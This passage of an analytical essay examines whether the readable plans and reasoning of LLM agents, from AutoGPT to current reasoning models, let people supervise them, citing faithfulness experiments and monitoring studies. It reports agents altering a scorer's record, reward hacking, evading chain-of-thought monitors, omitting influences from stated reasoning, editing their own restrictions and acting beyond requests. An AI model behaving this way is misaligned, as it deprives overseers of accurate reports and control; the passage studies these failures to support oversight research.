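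A goal stated in English is still open to interpretation. Herd strongly objected to one popular suggestion, "reducing suffering", because an agent could do so by killing everyone who might suffer. Even a modest request can lead an agent to do something unexpected. Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, said he asked AutoGPT to find people who advertised tax avoidance schemes, and that it found them and then tried to report them to the tax authority without being asked.

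Safety goals can also conflict, because an agent told to keep its goals fixed has a reason to resist a person who wants to correct them. Herd acknowledged this, and also that a long series of subgoals could crowd out the original goal or that the goal's meaning could drift as the agent learned. Capable agents would also write far more text than anyone could read, so people would need software to find the dangerous parts.

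Other designers wanted to build safety into the scaffold itself. One component would propose plans, another would evaluate them, and a person could choose among them before a third component carried out the chosen plan. The agent's memory would be a database that people could inspect and edit. AutoGPT had little of this, since the same model planned and acted in a continuous loop.

### Whether ability from scaffolds is safer

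A developer can build an agent of a given ability by putting a modest model in an elaborate scaffold or by training a much larger model that needs hardly any scaffold. Some optimists preferred the scaffold because people design its steps and can check the text that passes between them. They also thought a smaller model was less likely to be able to deceive its developers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that the safest path might be to improve agents' memory and tools while keeping the underlying model at about GPT-4's level.

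On this view, faster progress on scaffolds might even be good. If companies spend billions on models and neglect scaffolds, a small effort on scaffolds later could suddenly make agents much more capable. Working on scaffolds early uses up some of those easy gains. Suppose it brings powerful AI one day closer at first but delays later progress by half a day. That trade is worthwhile if a day of safety research in the later period, when researchers can study more dangerous systems, is worth more than two days now.

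The weakness of this argument is that it holds only if ability stays the same. A better scaffold makes a model more useful, which gives companies a reason to invest in larger models. Estimates of compute-equivalent gain suggest that scaffolds can substitute for training compute, but developers can pursue both, and companies have done so since 2023.

### Objections to the premises

An agent's written plan may not determine what it does. AutoGPT's model wrote a plan and then a command, but the code ran only the command. The plan could therefore matter only by influencing which command the model wrote, and the model could write a sensible plan and then a command that didn't follow it. BabyAGI's task list had more effect because the code worked through it, but the model still decided how to do each task.

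Another objection is that a future underlying model may have aims of its own, and might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had a good reply for the agents of 2023. Nobody told the model that its outputs were driving an agent, so it had no reason to answer misleadingly. Its weights did not change while the agent ran, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. They also suggested having an older model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for danger and block any that failed.

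That reply is much weaker now, because developers train models inside agent loops and every prompt describes the tools the model can use. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reasoned about whether the scorer would read the record of their work, and some tried to alter that record. A model with this much information about its situation could also leave a note that looks harmless to a reviewer but is useful to a later call.

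Herd has since raised a different worry in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. An agent that thinks carefully about its goals might conclude that they differ from the ones it was given, because training gives a model tendencies that nobody has fully described and the user's instructions are only one influence on what it does. Herd accepts that training or other safeguards could delay this until a trustworthy agent can help solve the problem, but doesn't assume they will.

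Calls that are harmless individually may also cause harm together. Suppose the housing association asks its agent to cut repair costs. One call ranks tenants by how much their repairs cost, another drafts letters about the terms of their leases, and a third schedules inspections. Each step looks like ordinary office work, but the steps together put pressure on the tenants who report faults, many of whom may be old or disabled. Optimists answer that a reviewer can read the whole plan as well as each step. This works if the plan exists in one place before the agent starts, but not if each sub-agent writes its own plan or nobody notices the pattern until the letters have gone out.

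Readable scaffolds are also easy to copy and change. Anyone who can write English can edit a prompt. Herd expected an internet full of agents within a year, some with hostile goals like ChaosGPT's. Even without hostile intent, selection could make agents less safe. If programmers mostly copy the versions that accomplish the most, an agent that makes money unattended will spread faster than one that keeps stopping to ask permission. Agents can also edit the plain text of their own scaffolds, including the parts that restrict them.

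One reply to Herd was that OpenAI could stop a dangerous agent by closing its account, but it can't do this to an agent running on a downloaded model. Some optimists therefore argued for publishing what agents can and can't do, so that governments and the public have time to react. Publication also helps people who want to build better agents, but they usually know the limits of current models already, while a government may not.

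### Testing whether stated reasoning is complete

The best evidence on the first objection comes from 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added a hint to a question, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes chose the suggested answer and justified it in a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents' prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 had not made these mistakes when they tried it, but they gave no figures.

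In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six types of hint included sycophancy hints, which appeal to the user's opinion, and others that place the answer in metadata or suggest how to exploit the grader. The 41,832 total runs match one run without a hint and six with hints for every question and model.

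The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs that contained a hint. Young looked only at these, because there is no influence to acknowledge if the hint made no difference. He then used a pattern-matching program and a panel of three language models to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

| Group of influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
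| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 models | 89.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest | 39.7% |
| Sycophancy hints, all models | 53.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |

A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size, so a company can't assume that a larger model will be more open about its reasons. The sycophancy result also counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first reply, because real agents read other people's opinions all the time in emails, web pages and users' instructions.

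These percentages depend heavily on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was, in the worst case, barely better than chance. The difference between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of method, but a gap of a few points between two models means little.

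A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then leave it out of their answers. But final answers are usually shorter, and a keyword search can't distinguish an admission from a passing mention. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of this information. AutoGPT's users could read everything the model wrote, but companies now often hide a model's full reasoning.

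*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the method itself. Its experiments used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a right or wrong option that the model had not originally chosen. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to notice a fact it had overlooked and give that fact as its reason. A model can also mention the professor in a final check even if the opinion played no part in its reasoning. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, that were not trained as reasoning models, so they don't show how often this accounts for Young's results.

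Monitoring a long job also offers more chances to notice a bad influence than checking one answer does. Suppose the influence affects ten separate steps, and the model discloses it 40% of the time. If the disclosures were independent, a monitor would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. They probably aren't independent, since a model that leaves out a motive once may do so throughout. But the model would have to keep the motive hidden through many steps of reasoning and action, which is harder than omitting it from one exam answer.

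### How training moved the plan into the model

AutoGPT prompted its model for a plan, whereas reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to plan without being prompted to. This training treats the reasoning very differently from how a scaffold treats a plan.

Let *x* be the task, *z* the model's reasoning and *y* its final output. If the reward *R*(*y*) depends only on the result, the simplest form of training changes the weights θ in the direction

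E[*R*(*y*) × (∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z* | *x*) + ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *z*))].

E is an average over many attempts, and each ∇ term is the change in the weights that makes that piece of text more likely. The same reward multiplies both terms, so a successful attempt makes its reasoning more likely, whether or not that reasoning accurately explains why the model succeeded. Much of the reasoning stays readable because the model first learned from human writing and because later steps use earlier ones, but the reward itself does nothing to keep it readable.

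A developer could penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, but this can make the reasoning look better while rewarding the model for hiding its cheating. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning the cheating brings a penalty of 0.8. Cheating openly then earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1.

Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Astra did better on alignment tests. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, as Mowshowitz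 notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Changes to a model's architecture could make even less of its reasoning readable. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the original report confused, without giving details. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique, which might lead to models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

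### What survives in current agents

Plain-language goals remain an advantage. Someone who wants a coding agent to repair a program can describe the fault in a sentence, and the model will usually understand what counts as a repair. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went too far in claiming that plain-language goals avoid the problem of misspecified rewards. Even GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, which their essay lists as a source of the problem. Current agents get much more reinforcement learning, and they sometimes cheat on tests even when they have evidently understood the instructions.

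The record of an agent's actions has proved more reliable than its explanations. The scaffold has to parse a tool call to run it, so a log kept by ordinary code shows exactly what the agent asked for. A model can't hide an action by leaving it out of its reasoning. The log may still be hard to interpret if the action was to run a long program, and it doesn't show why the agent chose that action.

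Written plans can also matter, because editing a coding agent's task list or notes can change what the agent does next. A developer can test how much a plan matters by altering one step and checking whether the agent's actions change. If the actions stay the same, reading the plan is a poor way to supervise the agent.

A model's reasoning remains useful as evidence, even though it is incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo "piensa" la IA* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the work. The agents had written a great deal about what they were trying to do. Investigators can't count on such evidence from a model that has learned to leave its aims out of its reasoning.

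The strongest parts of the 2023 case for readable reasoning depended on a model that had not been trained inside the agent loop, did little reasoning beyond what the prompt requested and knew almost nothing about the program around it. AutoGPT met those conditions, but current agents don't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring both reasoning and actions as one of several layers of protection. OpenAI also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a restriction that works even when a model's reasoning reveals nothing.
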